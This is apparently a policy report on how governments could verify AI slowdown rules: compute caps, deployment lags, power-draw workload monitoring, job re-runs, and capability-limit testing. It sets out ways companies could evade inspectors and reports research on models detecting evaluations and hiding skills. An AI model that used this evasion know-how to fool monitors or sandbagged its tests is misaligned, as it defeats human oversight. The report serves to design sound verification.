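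The simplest definition that meets these conditions counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield would exclude some work because they want companies to use their remaining compute for safety and to keep giving outsiders access to models. Outside access spreads power and lets the public learn what the models can do. If auditors had trouble applying the definition, they could drop the exclusions for narrow safety work and narrow product development and count that work as capabilities too.

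Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work toward the cap by mistake than leave out work that speeds up AI progress. Suppose a company may use at most 20 percent of its compute for capabilities research, and auditors misclassify work that uses 5 percent. If they wrongly count harmless work, the company can use only 15 percent for capabilities research, which is annoying for the company but still slows AI progress. If they wrongly exclude capabilities research, the company can use 25 percent, a quarter more than the rule allows.

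Three invented projects illustrate this approach. In the first, a safety team trains a model to stop claiming that it has tested code when it has not. The aim is honesty, but the model also gets better at finding its own mistakes. The project should count as capabilities research under the preference for over-inclusion, and it also counts under Dean and Larsen's definition. The company could fairly complain that the rule discourages useful safety work. But if a safety benefit were enough for an exemption, almost any project that made models more reliable could qualify.

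In the second project, a product team adapts a model to fill in a hospital's insurance forms. This could be exempt because it looks like narrow product development. If the team instead improved a general programming assistant, the work should count, because the company's researchers could use the assistant to build the next model. The company might call both projects product development, so the auditor would need to check what the finished model can do.

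In the third project, a researcher tests a new training method on eight chips for an afternoon. This is capabilities research by any ordinary definition, but Westover and Sheffield treat work that needs very little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a cap on compute, since eight chips hardly change the total. The method could still prove valuable, but the company would usually need much more compute to confirm that it works in a large model, and the cap would limit that compute.

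### Cap the compute or delay the models?

The main alternative to a compute cap is to stop companies from using their newest models to build the next ones. A deployment lag would let them use a model for AI research only after it reached a certain age, which the AI Futures Project suggested should be nine months. A freeze would bar them from using any model above a fixed capability level for AI research. Companies could keep training new models in both cases.

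In August, the AI Futures Project set out several advantages of a lag. Going without the newest model slows a company's research substantially only if AI speeds up research a lot, so people who doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion have less reason to object. Compared with a cap, a lag allows faster progress at lower capability levels and slower progress at higher ones, where the group thinks mistakes would be more dangerous. It also delays the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals. The public would probably get each new model before the company's researchers could use it, which would give society some time to react.

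The best argument for a cap on research compute is that it takes effect immediately and limits something research clearly needs. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes an estimate by the research organization METR that AI caused 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. After allowing for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the speed-up to AI.

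Tadepalli illustrates the relationship with a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Labor includes work by AI as well as by people. If a company cut its research compute from 66 to 20 percent of its total compute and nothing else changed, software progress would continue at about 58 percent of its earlier speed. If a lag reduced labor by the same proportion instead, progress would slow to about 52 percent. So the formula alone is not a reason to prefer caps, because the effect of each policy depends on how much compute or labor it removes. A cap would probably reduce labor too, since AI systems that do research also need chips.

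Under a lag, an auditor can establish a model's age fairly easily, but must also decide whether each job counts as AI research. A programmer who asks a new model to fix a file might be working on the company's website or on its training software. Lifland adds that employees could use the version sold to customers, or a rival's newer model, and bring the results back into the company, so he thinks a lag also needs verified reports of how companies use their compute.

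Small violations may matter more under a lag than under a cap. A few minutes with a new model use almost no compute but could produce a valuable idea, while a few minutes of misclassified work under a cap make no practical difference. But a company probably could not automate much of its research through occasional secret conversations with the model, and heavier use would leave more evidence.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, think caps are about as good as lags or slightly better. Their preference for caps is slight at most, even though Dean helped write the cap proposal. If politics were no obstacle, they would combine the two to get the cap's immediate slowdown and the lag's longer-term benefits. If one were much more feasible, they would support that one.

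They were responding to Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher who prefers blocking internal deployment to reallocating compute. They say Hubinger mostly has in mind a system in which the decision to block depends on a risk assessment. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to one such system, in which a company must convince auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. Nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a dangerously capable model, so Westover expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to approve. A fixed nine-month lag would avoid that difficulty because permission to deploy a model would depend only on its age.

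### How much harmless work should a rule catch?

IFP wants governments to specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and to move resources away from those activities only after they cross a threshold. The freed compute could go to customers, new applications or safety. This narrow approach would burden legitimate users the least, and IFP thinks it would still let AI improve much faster than it does today. But a company could evade the limit by describing its research as an activity that isn't on the list. Westover and Sheffield's broader definition would make that harder, though some honest safety researchers would have to compete for the compute allowed under the cap.

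Deployment lags involve the same choice. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game. Without exceptions, safety researchers would have to use older models, even if the dangers they study appear only in newer ones.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) modeled a company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capabilities research. Assuming a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the model shows that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51 percent. That is within one percentage point of the result under the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. On those numbers, regulators might achieve nearly as much by requiring more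 safety research without restricting capabilities research.

That conclusion depends on the compute being used for safety research. Gan also finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how well safety research will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. Companies would have the most reason to label such mixed work as safety.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a way to avoid some of these judgments. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share for capabilities research would fund the work alone, and its rivals could use the results. The share would start at about 5 percent, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it effectively went to capabilities, and rise toward 25 percent if the results were good. Auditors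 would mainly have to check that the company had published its work. But companies would be reluctant to use their best code and methods in experiments they had to publish, so some of the safety research might be less relevant to the models they sell.

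## Can inspectors tell what declared chips are used for?

A cap on capabilities research works only if someone can check how a company divides its compute. In experiments published in 2026, researchers could usually tell from a chip's power use whether it was training a model. Inspectors could use this method to catch a company that reports a training run as customer service. The method would not catch a company that generates training data and calls the work customer service, because the chips behave the same way whoever receives the output. To detect that, inspectors would have to read internal records and trace the data, and companies and militaries have good reasons to keep both secret.

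### What a company would report

Lifland wants AI companies to report regularly on how they use their compute and outside auditors to check the reports, which he calls verified compute allocation disclosures. He thinks nearly every plan for slowing AI, short of switching off the chips, needs these disclosures because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Auditors would have to confirm that the compute they can see matches the report and that the company has no hidden compute, for example at a secret site.

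A week later, Dean and Larsen described how the reports could work. A company would log every job in a database, along with the GPU-hours it used (a GPU is the most common kind of AI chip). The entry for a research job would include its owner, code and datasets, and links to any AI agent that started it. The entry for a customer's job would include the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the output was later used for training. It would also include the conversation, unless the company had agreed to keep no copy.

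AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would convert the compute of its different chips to a common unit and estimate how much was idle because chips were broken, in reserve or newly installed. The table shows the result for an example company, as shares of its total compute.

| Use of compute | Before the cap | Under a 20 percent cap |
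|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer service whose output the company trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer service | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together count toward the cap.

The company would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and a list of discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If a tenth of the compute in that category really went to capabilities research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects was mislabeled would be 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be 45 percent. Someone would still have to recognize from the company's description that the project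 was mislabeled.

Dean and Larsen want companies to make these disclosures where false statements have consequences. They would start with the safety frameworks that companies publish under the California law SB 53, and later use financial filings or a dedicated regulation. They expect executives would investigate their own companies to avoid signing something false. But employees could deceive the executives, much as Soviet diplomats may have believed the false declarations they delivered.

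### How much could a company hide?

Dean and Larsen do not think this basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Two of the seven attacks they list especially worry them because neither requires an outright lie. A company could have capabilities research done on another firm's chips, or it could interpret the definition of capabilities research in its own favor when classifying its projects.

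They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under heavy pressure. Since the disclosure divides up all of a company's compute, the 6 percent is most naturally a share of that total. A company under a 20 percent cap could then use

20% + 6% = 26%

of its compute for capabilities research, which is 30 percent more than the rule allows. If the 6 percent were instead a share of the reported capabilities research, the true figure would be only 21.2 percent. Any law that adopts the estimate would need to specify which it means.

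Even with the larger error, the cap would still slow software progress to about 66 percent of its unrestricted speed, instead of 58 percent, by Ryan Greenblatt's formula and with labor unchanged. An error of the same size would weaken a stricter cap more. Under a 5 percent cap, the company could do more than twice as much capabilities research as permitted.

Six percent of a leading company's compute is also a lot in absolute terms. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and related infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Six percent of that is about $600 million, more than the $433 million Anthropic spent in all of 2023.

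The 6 percent is an estimate for a proposed system, and Dean and Larsen write that they are not very confident in any particular detail of their plan. It is also easy to confuse with a figure Anthropic published in September. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that safety work took about 6 percent of the company's research and development compute during one week. The share of Anthropic's total compute would be smaller. In the example above, non-capabilities research is 4 percent of total compute but about 6 percent of research compute, so a company could truthfully report either number.

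### Stronger checks

Auditors who have only the company's database cannot know whether its entries are true. Researchers have proposed several ways to check the entries against something the company does not control. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, distinguishes three complementary approaches to verification: oversight, proof and infrastructure. The table sorts the main proposals roughly into these three groups.

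| Approach and check | Maturity | Access needed | Relabeling it catches | Relabeling it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight: auditors read logs and question staff | Possible now | Code, data, plans and employees | Capabilities research under another name | Projects with a convincing false purpose |
| Proof: auditors re-run a sample of jobs | Simplest for inference | The model, inputs and outputs | A job that used a different model from the one in the log | A real job with a false purpose |
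| Proof: the company supplies cryptographic proofs | Early systems for inference | The company's cooperation, but not its model | Output from an undeclared model | A real job with a false purpose |
| Infrastructure: power meters and probes | Simulations and tests on single chips | Power cables at the building or inside servers | Training that the company calls inference or idle time | Data generation that it calls customer service |
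| Infrastructure: network recording | Designs | Every relevant cable, plus physical security | Jobs and data transfers missing from the log | A false purpose for recorded traffic |
| Infrastructure: tamper-resistant chips | Partly designed | New or modified chips | False reports of how much computing a job used | A false purpose for an accurate report |
| Infrastructure: a jointly trusted data center | Designs | Secret records, examined on site | False purposes that the records contradict | False purposes that the records support |

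### Reading a chip's power use

Workload classification can work because training and inference use power differently. Each training step runs examples through the model, calculates how the model's weights should change, and updates them. Calculating the changes takes about twice as many operations as running the examples. Memory speed limits the update, so power use drops briefly while it happens. Inference only runs the input through the model.

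In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the sensors already built into Nvidia chips to record nine readings a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. Their software could tell training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. They then disguised training in 20 ways and tested the software on each disguise without letting it learn from examples of that disguise. It did well on most, but accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest.

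The software also misclassified about 3 percent of other work as training. An honest company that ran 10,000 jobs, none of them training, would therefore have to explain about 300 flagged jobs. A company hiding training could cite the same error rate to dismiss a real detection as a false alarm.

A cloud company can use these built-in readings to check its customers, because a customer who rents a chip does not control the underlying system. But a company that owns its chips could falsify the readings or replay old ones. The tamper-resistant equipment that would prevent this does not exist yet, according to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026).

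An inspector's own sensor would avoid that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models new to the software.

The researchers also tried four disguises, and their software caught three of them at least 99 percent of the time. In the fourth, the chip mostly ran inference and occasionally trained a small part of the model. The software caught this only 48 to 88 percent of the time, depending on the model, but at least 98 percent of the time after the researchers added a rule that looked for the brief drop in power during an update. Inspectors would need to get inside the servers to install such probes and probably stay on site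 to guard them.

Scher and Thiergart had expected many methods of this kind to be easy to fool. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they suggested that a state could make training look like inference by running it 20 percent more slowly, a slowdown it could easily accept. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment slowed training more, by 28 to 69 percent. But a government might accept even a 69 percent slowdown, and its engineers would have more time to invent disguises than the two researchers did.

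### Does the chip match its declaration?

Inspectors could also check whether a chip is doing what its owner declared, which is a simpler question. Scher and Thiergart proposed that an inspector record a chip's power use while reviewing the code to confirm that the work is permitted. Later, the inspector would only have to compare new recordings with this reference. A cheater would then have to imitate the power use of one particular job, which is harder than just not looking like training.

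*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a monitor that reads a chip's supply current to detect undeclared work. The test used a single H200, and the declared work was inference with one small model, plus idle periods. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds. The episodes lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the result is compatible with as many as six false alarms an hour on a busy chip.

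The reference recording is the weak point, because the chip's owner controls what runs on the chip while the inspector records. Kimpson simulated an owner who secretly trained during part of the recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference data was enough to make the monitor miss all training that used one disguise. The monitor raised no extra alarms on permitted work and still caught more than 99 percent of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it with an ordinary training run would have thought it was working. Inspectors would have to control the chip during the recording and test the monitor with well-disguised training.

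This method also requires the owner to declare everything the chip may do. That was easy with one small model, but a company that serves many models to changing numbers of customers would need a much larger reference. An alarm means only that the chip did undeclared work, which could be forbidden training, a scientific calculation or a new product that somebody forgot to report.

### Measuring a whole data center

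Probing every chip would be laborious, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter on a building's power supply would be enough to detect training. When many chips train a model together, they calculate, then exchange results, and repeat this cycle about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls with the cycle. In simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

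The best disguise was to drastically vary the amount of work in each cycle. This hid up to 73 percent of the five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 percent of the runs. Small-scale tests suggested that a company using this disguise would need 93 to 267 percent more compute to train an equally good model.

These results come from simulated power data, and the simulated run accounted for about 90 percent of the AI workload's peak power. A company that spread its capabilities research over many small experiments would not produce such a clear cycle in its power use. Other work with a similar cycle could set off false alarms.

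A meter is less useful for limiting the total amount of hidden work. Every operation uses energy, but the amount depends on the data and on the format of the numbers, both of which the owner chooses. The most work an owner could hide is roughly

(declared operations × uncertainty about the energy each one needs) ÷ (lowest possible energy per hidden operation),

plus a smaller amount for uncertainty about cooling and other overhead. Suppose declared work takes up half of a chip's capacity, and inspectors know only that each operation uses between 1 and 1.5 units of energy. If a hidden operation can use as little as 0.8 units, the owner could hide work worth 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 31 percent of capacity.

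For an Nvidia A100 the limit was much worse. Kimpson and colleagues calculated that inspectors using only power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 percent because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. The researchers also found a schedule that would hide at least 41 percent. The limit fell to 5.9 percent if inspectors could re-run the declared work under the same conditions and apply other restrictions. So power meters would be much more useful to inspectors who can also check what the declared jobs were.

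### Running the jobs again

An auditor could check an entry in a company's log by running the job again on a trusted chip. If the entry lists a question, a model and an answer, giving that model the same question should produce nearly the same answer, with possible small differences because chips can round numbers slightly differently.

If about 1 percent of the text normally differs, a company might try to evade this method by using an undeclared model for 1 percent of its answers and blaming normal variation. One participant in the online discussion of *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* argues that an auditor could catch this by checking each answer separately, because normal variation affects a few words in each answer, while an answer from the wrong model would differ far more throughout.

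Auditors would not have to repeat much of the work, since they need to find only one false entry. If 1 percent of entries were false, auditors who re-ran 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. They would have to select large jobs with higher probability, because otherwise a company could hide a huge training run in a single entry.

Training can be checked in a similar way. An auditor would start from a saved copy of the model, repeat a short stretch of training, and compare the result with the next saved copy. The auditor would need the company's model, training code and data, which are among its most valuable secrets.

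Cryptography might let a company prove what it ran without handing over the model. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) described FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then proves mathematically that this model produced each response. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with a slowdown. But they would not show what else the chips were doing. Kimpson and colleagues also cite research in which a "hollow" model that needs little compute passed proofs of this kind. A company might use such a model to exaggerate how much of its compute went to inference.

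Both methods would work best under a simple rule that chips may do nothing but run approved models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, thinks such checks are useful and could support a global pause on training, but warns against putting most technical and political effort into them. That warning seems right for a cap on capabilities research, because a company under a 20 percent cap may still train models. Auditors would need to verify that training too, which Lui considers the harder technical task.

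Even a rule that permitted only inference would have a gap. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* suggests that governments could safely let owners run large amounts of inference on an older model such as Llama 3.3 70B, but notes that this might be wrong if people can use the output to make very good training data, as Microsoft did for phi-4.

Re-running answers would also not expose a partner firm that turns them into training data, because an approved model did produce every answer. Dean and Larsen's log would let an auditor check the datasets in the company's next training run. But the partner could paraphrase the answers first, so searching for exact copies would not be enough.

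### Recording the network

Re-running logged jobs cannot uncover a job that is missing from the log. Network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable, could help find such jobs. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps record a data center's traffic and a secure computing environment inside the building examines it. The environment re-runs some of the work and produces a report in a format both sides have approved. Confidential data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

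Two rival governments could in principle use this design without having to trust the same chip. Several machines would repeat each other's calculations, and inspectors would look for disagreements. Owners could add the equipment, made mostly from off-the-shelf parts, to existing data centers. But guards and inspectors would have to make sure that every relevant cable ran through a tap and that nobody rewired the building later, which would be a lot of work at a site with many thousands of chips.

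Changing the chips might eventually be more convenient. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that could report how much compute a job used, what data went into it or which training techniques the developer used, without revealing everything else. The paper, which grew out of a 2024 workshop, still lists many possible attacks and open research questions. Other researchers are looking for signals that existing chips already provide. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), for example, found that delays in calculation and memory access can reveal patterns of use.

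Sources disagree about when these tools could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concluded that governments could verify rules on AI development in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) treats compute allocation as something inspectors could verify now or soon. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that the tools are not ready to deploy. David is not an expert, but this assessment fits the experiments, which mostly tested single chips or simulated buildings. On this view, a treaty that paused training today would probably require shutting down data centers until better tools allowed them to reopen.

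A full-scale trial would settle some of these questions. IFP recommends building a fully verifiable data center and setting up AI verification programs at two American research funders, DARPA and the National Science Foundation. Engineers could then measure how often the equipment raises false alarms when thousands of chips serve real customers.

### Would companies and militaries let inspectors in?

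Supporters of these methods argue that inspectors can check what they need to without learning much else. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* calls for the two countries to agree on a narrow set of claims to check, while companies withhold their models, customer data and unrelated details about their data centers. Amodo supplied the chips and sensors for both H200 experiments, so it presumably has a commercial interest in the idea. In May, more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed ways to produce trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026).

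Narrow claims could realistically answer some of inspectors' questions. A company would lose little by revealing that a chip was not training a model, or that an answer came from an approved model. But the instruments used to check these claims may collect far more information than the check requires. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to reconstruct the design of AI models and even their weights, the numbers that make up a model. A probe that an inspector installed to detect training could therefore help someone steal the model, unless both sides controlled the raw recordings.

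A slow meter on the building's power supply would reveal some information, but much less than a chip-level probe. The rhythm of a training run depends partly on the size of the model and the arrangement of the chips. The meter's data would better protect privacy but would lack the detail that helps the probe catch disguised training.

Confidentiality is harder to protect when auditors have to decide whether a project is capabilities research, because they would need to read the code, data and plans that a competitor would most like to see. Managed access could protect secrets unrelated to that question, but most of the secrets in a research log would bear on it.

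An AI system could read a company's files inside a sealed environment and report only its verdict, which would keep the company's secrets from the inspectors. The design in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* would allow only disclosures in a format agreed in advance. But the company would presumably want to examine the software before letting it read anything. The company could then test false project descriptions on its own copy until they passed. It would be harder to rehearse for a human auditor, but the auditor would remember what the files contained.

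Companies may accept this kind of access from auditors they know. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced a plan to give evaluators from several outside organizations access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. This is good evidence that at least one leading company does not consider its secrets an absolute barrier. But Anthropic can choose its evaluators, which it could not do with inspectors sent by China.

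Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that concerns about access and security will make any talks between governments on AI safety fragile. Shih and colleagues are more hopeful, but they also write that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

Militaries would be the hardest case. A defense ministry that uses a commercial model would probably insist that the company keep no copy of its conversations. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, auditors would then know the account, the model and the amount of text, but could not read what the ministry had asked. A partner firm generating training data could request the same terms. If an agreement exempted military data centers altogether, a government could move its restricted research there.

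As a compromise, inspectors could count the chips in a military data center without examining the work, and treat all of its compute as capabilities research. This would follow Westover and Sheffield's preference for counting too much over counting too little. But ordinary military work would then use up a large part of a country's allowance, so defense ministries might well refuse.

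## Can a limit on what AI models can do be verified?

A limit on what models can do would avoid much of the argument over what counts as capabilities research, because it would apply to the resulting model whatever the developer called the work. A government would choose a test, such as a set of AI research tasks, and a score that puts a model over the limit. It could then forbid developers to build a model over the limit, let them build one but not use it inside the company, or let them release one only with certain safeguards.

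Companies already have voluntary versions of such limits. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve developers and lists capability thresholds among their shared elements. A capability threshold is the level at which a particular ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. But each developer writes its own policy, and a rival government would want more than the developer's word. It would have to trust four things, and relabeling could undermine each.

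| What the verifier must trust | How relabeling could undermine it | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has declared every relevant model | It presents a frontier model as a narrow product or an unfinished experiment | Records of training and internal use; interviews with staff |
| The tested model is the one in use | It gives a weaker model the same name | A secure comparison of the two models' files |
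| The test brings out the model's full ability | It presents a cheap test as the standard one | Inspectors who choose the tools and the budget |
| Later changes do not alter the answer | It calls new training "maintenance" and new tools "product features" | New tests after significant changes |

### Models that nobody has declared

Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfect set of tests would miss a model that inspectors did not know about. Checking a company's public products would not reveal models that it used only for cyberattacks or risky internal research. A dishonest company might also recognize the inspectors by their questions or internet addresses and give them different answers.

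Developers usually use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026). When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it had another model that had reached gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition. Acharya and Delaney reported in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that OpenAI would not release that model for months. In early 2026, companies offered several models, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected users, according to GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*. Outsiders knew that these models existed, but a company trying to evade a limit would have good reason to keep a model's existence secret.

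A company could also register a general model as something less important, such as a billing assistant, and instruct it to discuss only invoices. Inspectors who tried the product would find that it complies, but an employee who removed the instructions would have a frontier model. The rule would therefore have to cover what the model can do without its product restrictions.

A company might evade the limit even more effectively by calling its model an unfinished experiment. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and each copy can run before training ends. If the rule covered only finished models, or exempted research, a company could keep training indefinitely while its staff used the latest copy. The rule could prevent this by covering any copy that employees use for their work.

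Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers should disclose what their internal models can do, how staff use them, and what safeguards and oversight apply. Information about use would be particularly helpful against relabeling, because a company could hardly describe a model as an experiment if thousands of employees relied on it every day. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* counts a released model as an internal one if employees get a version with more capabilities or weaker safety filters, since a company could otherwise hide a stronger model under the released model's name.

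These disclosures still come from the developer. A foreign government could look for the effects of an undeclared model, such as unexplained economic or military gains. But two of the main uses of advanced AI, cyber operations and developing more AI, may be difficult to detect from outside, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Whistleblowers, interviews and spies would probably be more useful.

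### Is the tested model the one in use?

A developer could declare its model and then give inspectors a weaker one to test. To prevent this, a secure part of the chip could calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's file. The chip would calculate the hash during the test and again when the developer uses the model. Inspectors could compare the two codes without seeing the model.

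The same equipment could hide the test questions from the company, which might otherwise train its model to fail them, and show the inspectors only a pass or fail result. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has tried similar confidential testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The trial did little to test security, because the partners wanted it to succeed. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that proof of a model's identity was one to four years away. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work still warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government.

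Without such equipment, inspectors would have to rely on names and behavior. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same request to six OpenAI model names, 69,600 times in total over two months, and recorded the code OpenAI supplied to identify the system behind each answer. They received between 37 and 223 different codes for each name, including the four dated versions that developers and auditors widely treat as fixed.

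New hardware or server software can also change the code, so this does not show that OpenAI kept changing its models. For the same reason, an inspector could not have used the code to tell routine maintenance from a replacement model.

To check whether a model has changed, inspectors could ask it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. One such method distinguished 42 model versions with more than 95 percent accuracy using only eight questions. But a company that knew the questions could train a new model to answer them as the old one did, so this method is better for detecting accidental changes than deliberate fraud.

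### A low score may reflect the test

Even with the right model, inspectors' results depend on how they test it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out that a claim about a model's abilities that omits the test conditions is really a claim about those conditions.

The budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write, is one of the most important test conditions. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI Security Institute, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than evaluators usually allow. The table shows the average gain over the usual budget on five of the benchmarks.

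| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

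On another benchmark, a set of 71 hacking exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the maximum of 50 million tokens, so the evaluators had not found the limit of what any of them could do. Newer models usually gained more from large token budgets, so a test with a small fixed budget may underestimate each generation by more than the last.

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. The scoring was also generous. A model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was right, and in half the runs it learned after each attempt whether it had succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without. Generous scoring makes sense for a capability limit, at least for tasks such as hacking, where an attacker can also try repeatedly and see what works.

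Inspectors should choose the testing budget themselves, because a company close to the limit would prefer a small one and could truthfully call it standard practice. They should also look for the best a model can do, whereas most benchmarks report an average over many tasks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that a small number of long tasks, where evaluators can fix problems by hand, can reveal more about a model's best performance. It also warns that benchmarks can overstate ability, because a model can be trained for any task defined precisely enough to score. A model could then score above the limit without being dangerous.

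### Models that recognize a test

A model may also deliberately do badly on tests, because its developer trained it to or because it acquired the tendency some other way. To hide an ability only from inspectors, it would have to recognize when it was being tested.

Many models can tell evaluations from real use fairly well. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 413 evaluations and 333 real uses. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, would rate the evaluation as more test-like about 89 percent of the time. The weakest models would do so 76 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50 percent. In all three commercial model families, the newest model did best. The researchers consider these results an upper bound on what models notice unprompted, though a model could have concealed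 its ability in this test too.

Recognizing a test does not always change a model's behavior. *SayDo* (2026), a November study of models that control robots, searched the models' written reasoning on dangerous tasks for signs that they suspected a test. It found such signs in 19 percent of cases where the model gave a single answer and 6 percent of cases where it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the cases where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since an obviously dangerous task could both look like a test and prompt more caution. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior.

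These studies mostly concern whether models behave safely, but verifying a capability limit depends more on whether models hide skills. Still, evaluators already have trouble interpreting some results. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess whether a frontier model was misaligned because the model mentioned being tested so often. An agreement would have to specify whether a developer may use a model after such an inconclusive result.

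Access to a model's internal calculations could help. In a 2025 experiment, researchers trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it would with real users. Inspectors would need much deeper access to do the same. Scher and Thiergart caution that it may be impossible to prove that a sufficiently advanced model has shown its full ability.

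### What can change after the test

A model can pass inspection and later become part of a more capable system. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways this can happen without any improvement in the underlying model. The first is to let the model use more computation on each problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

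A second way to improve a model's performance is to add tools. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first AI agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. A third way is to give the model restricted data or equipment. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialized data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. A defense ministry could add classified data that no inspector had seen.

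Developers also keep training models after release. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o unusually agreeable, and the company reversed it within four days. The model kept the same name throughout. A developer could describe much larger changes as maintenance, and old test results would still appear to apply to the changed model.

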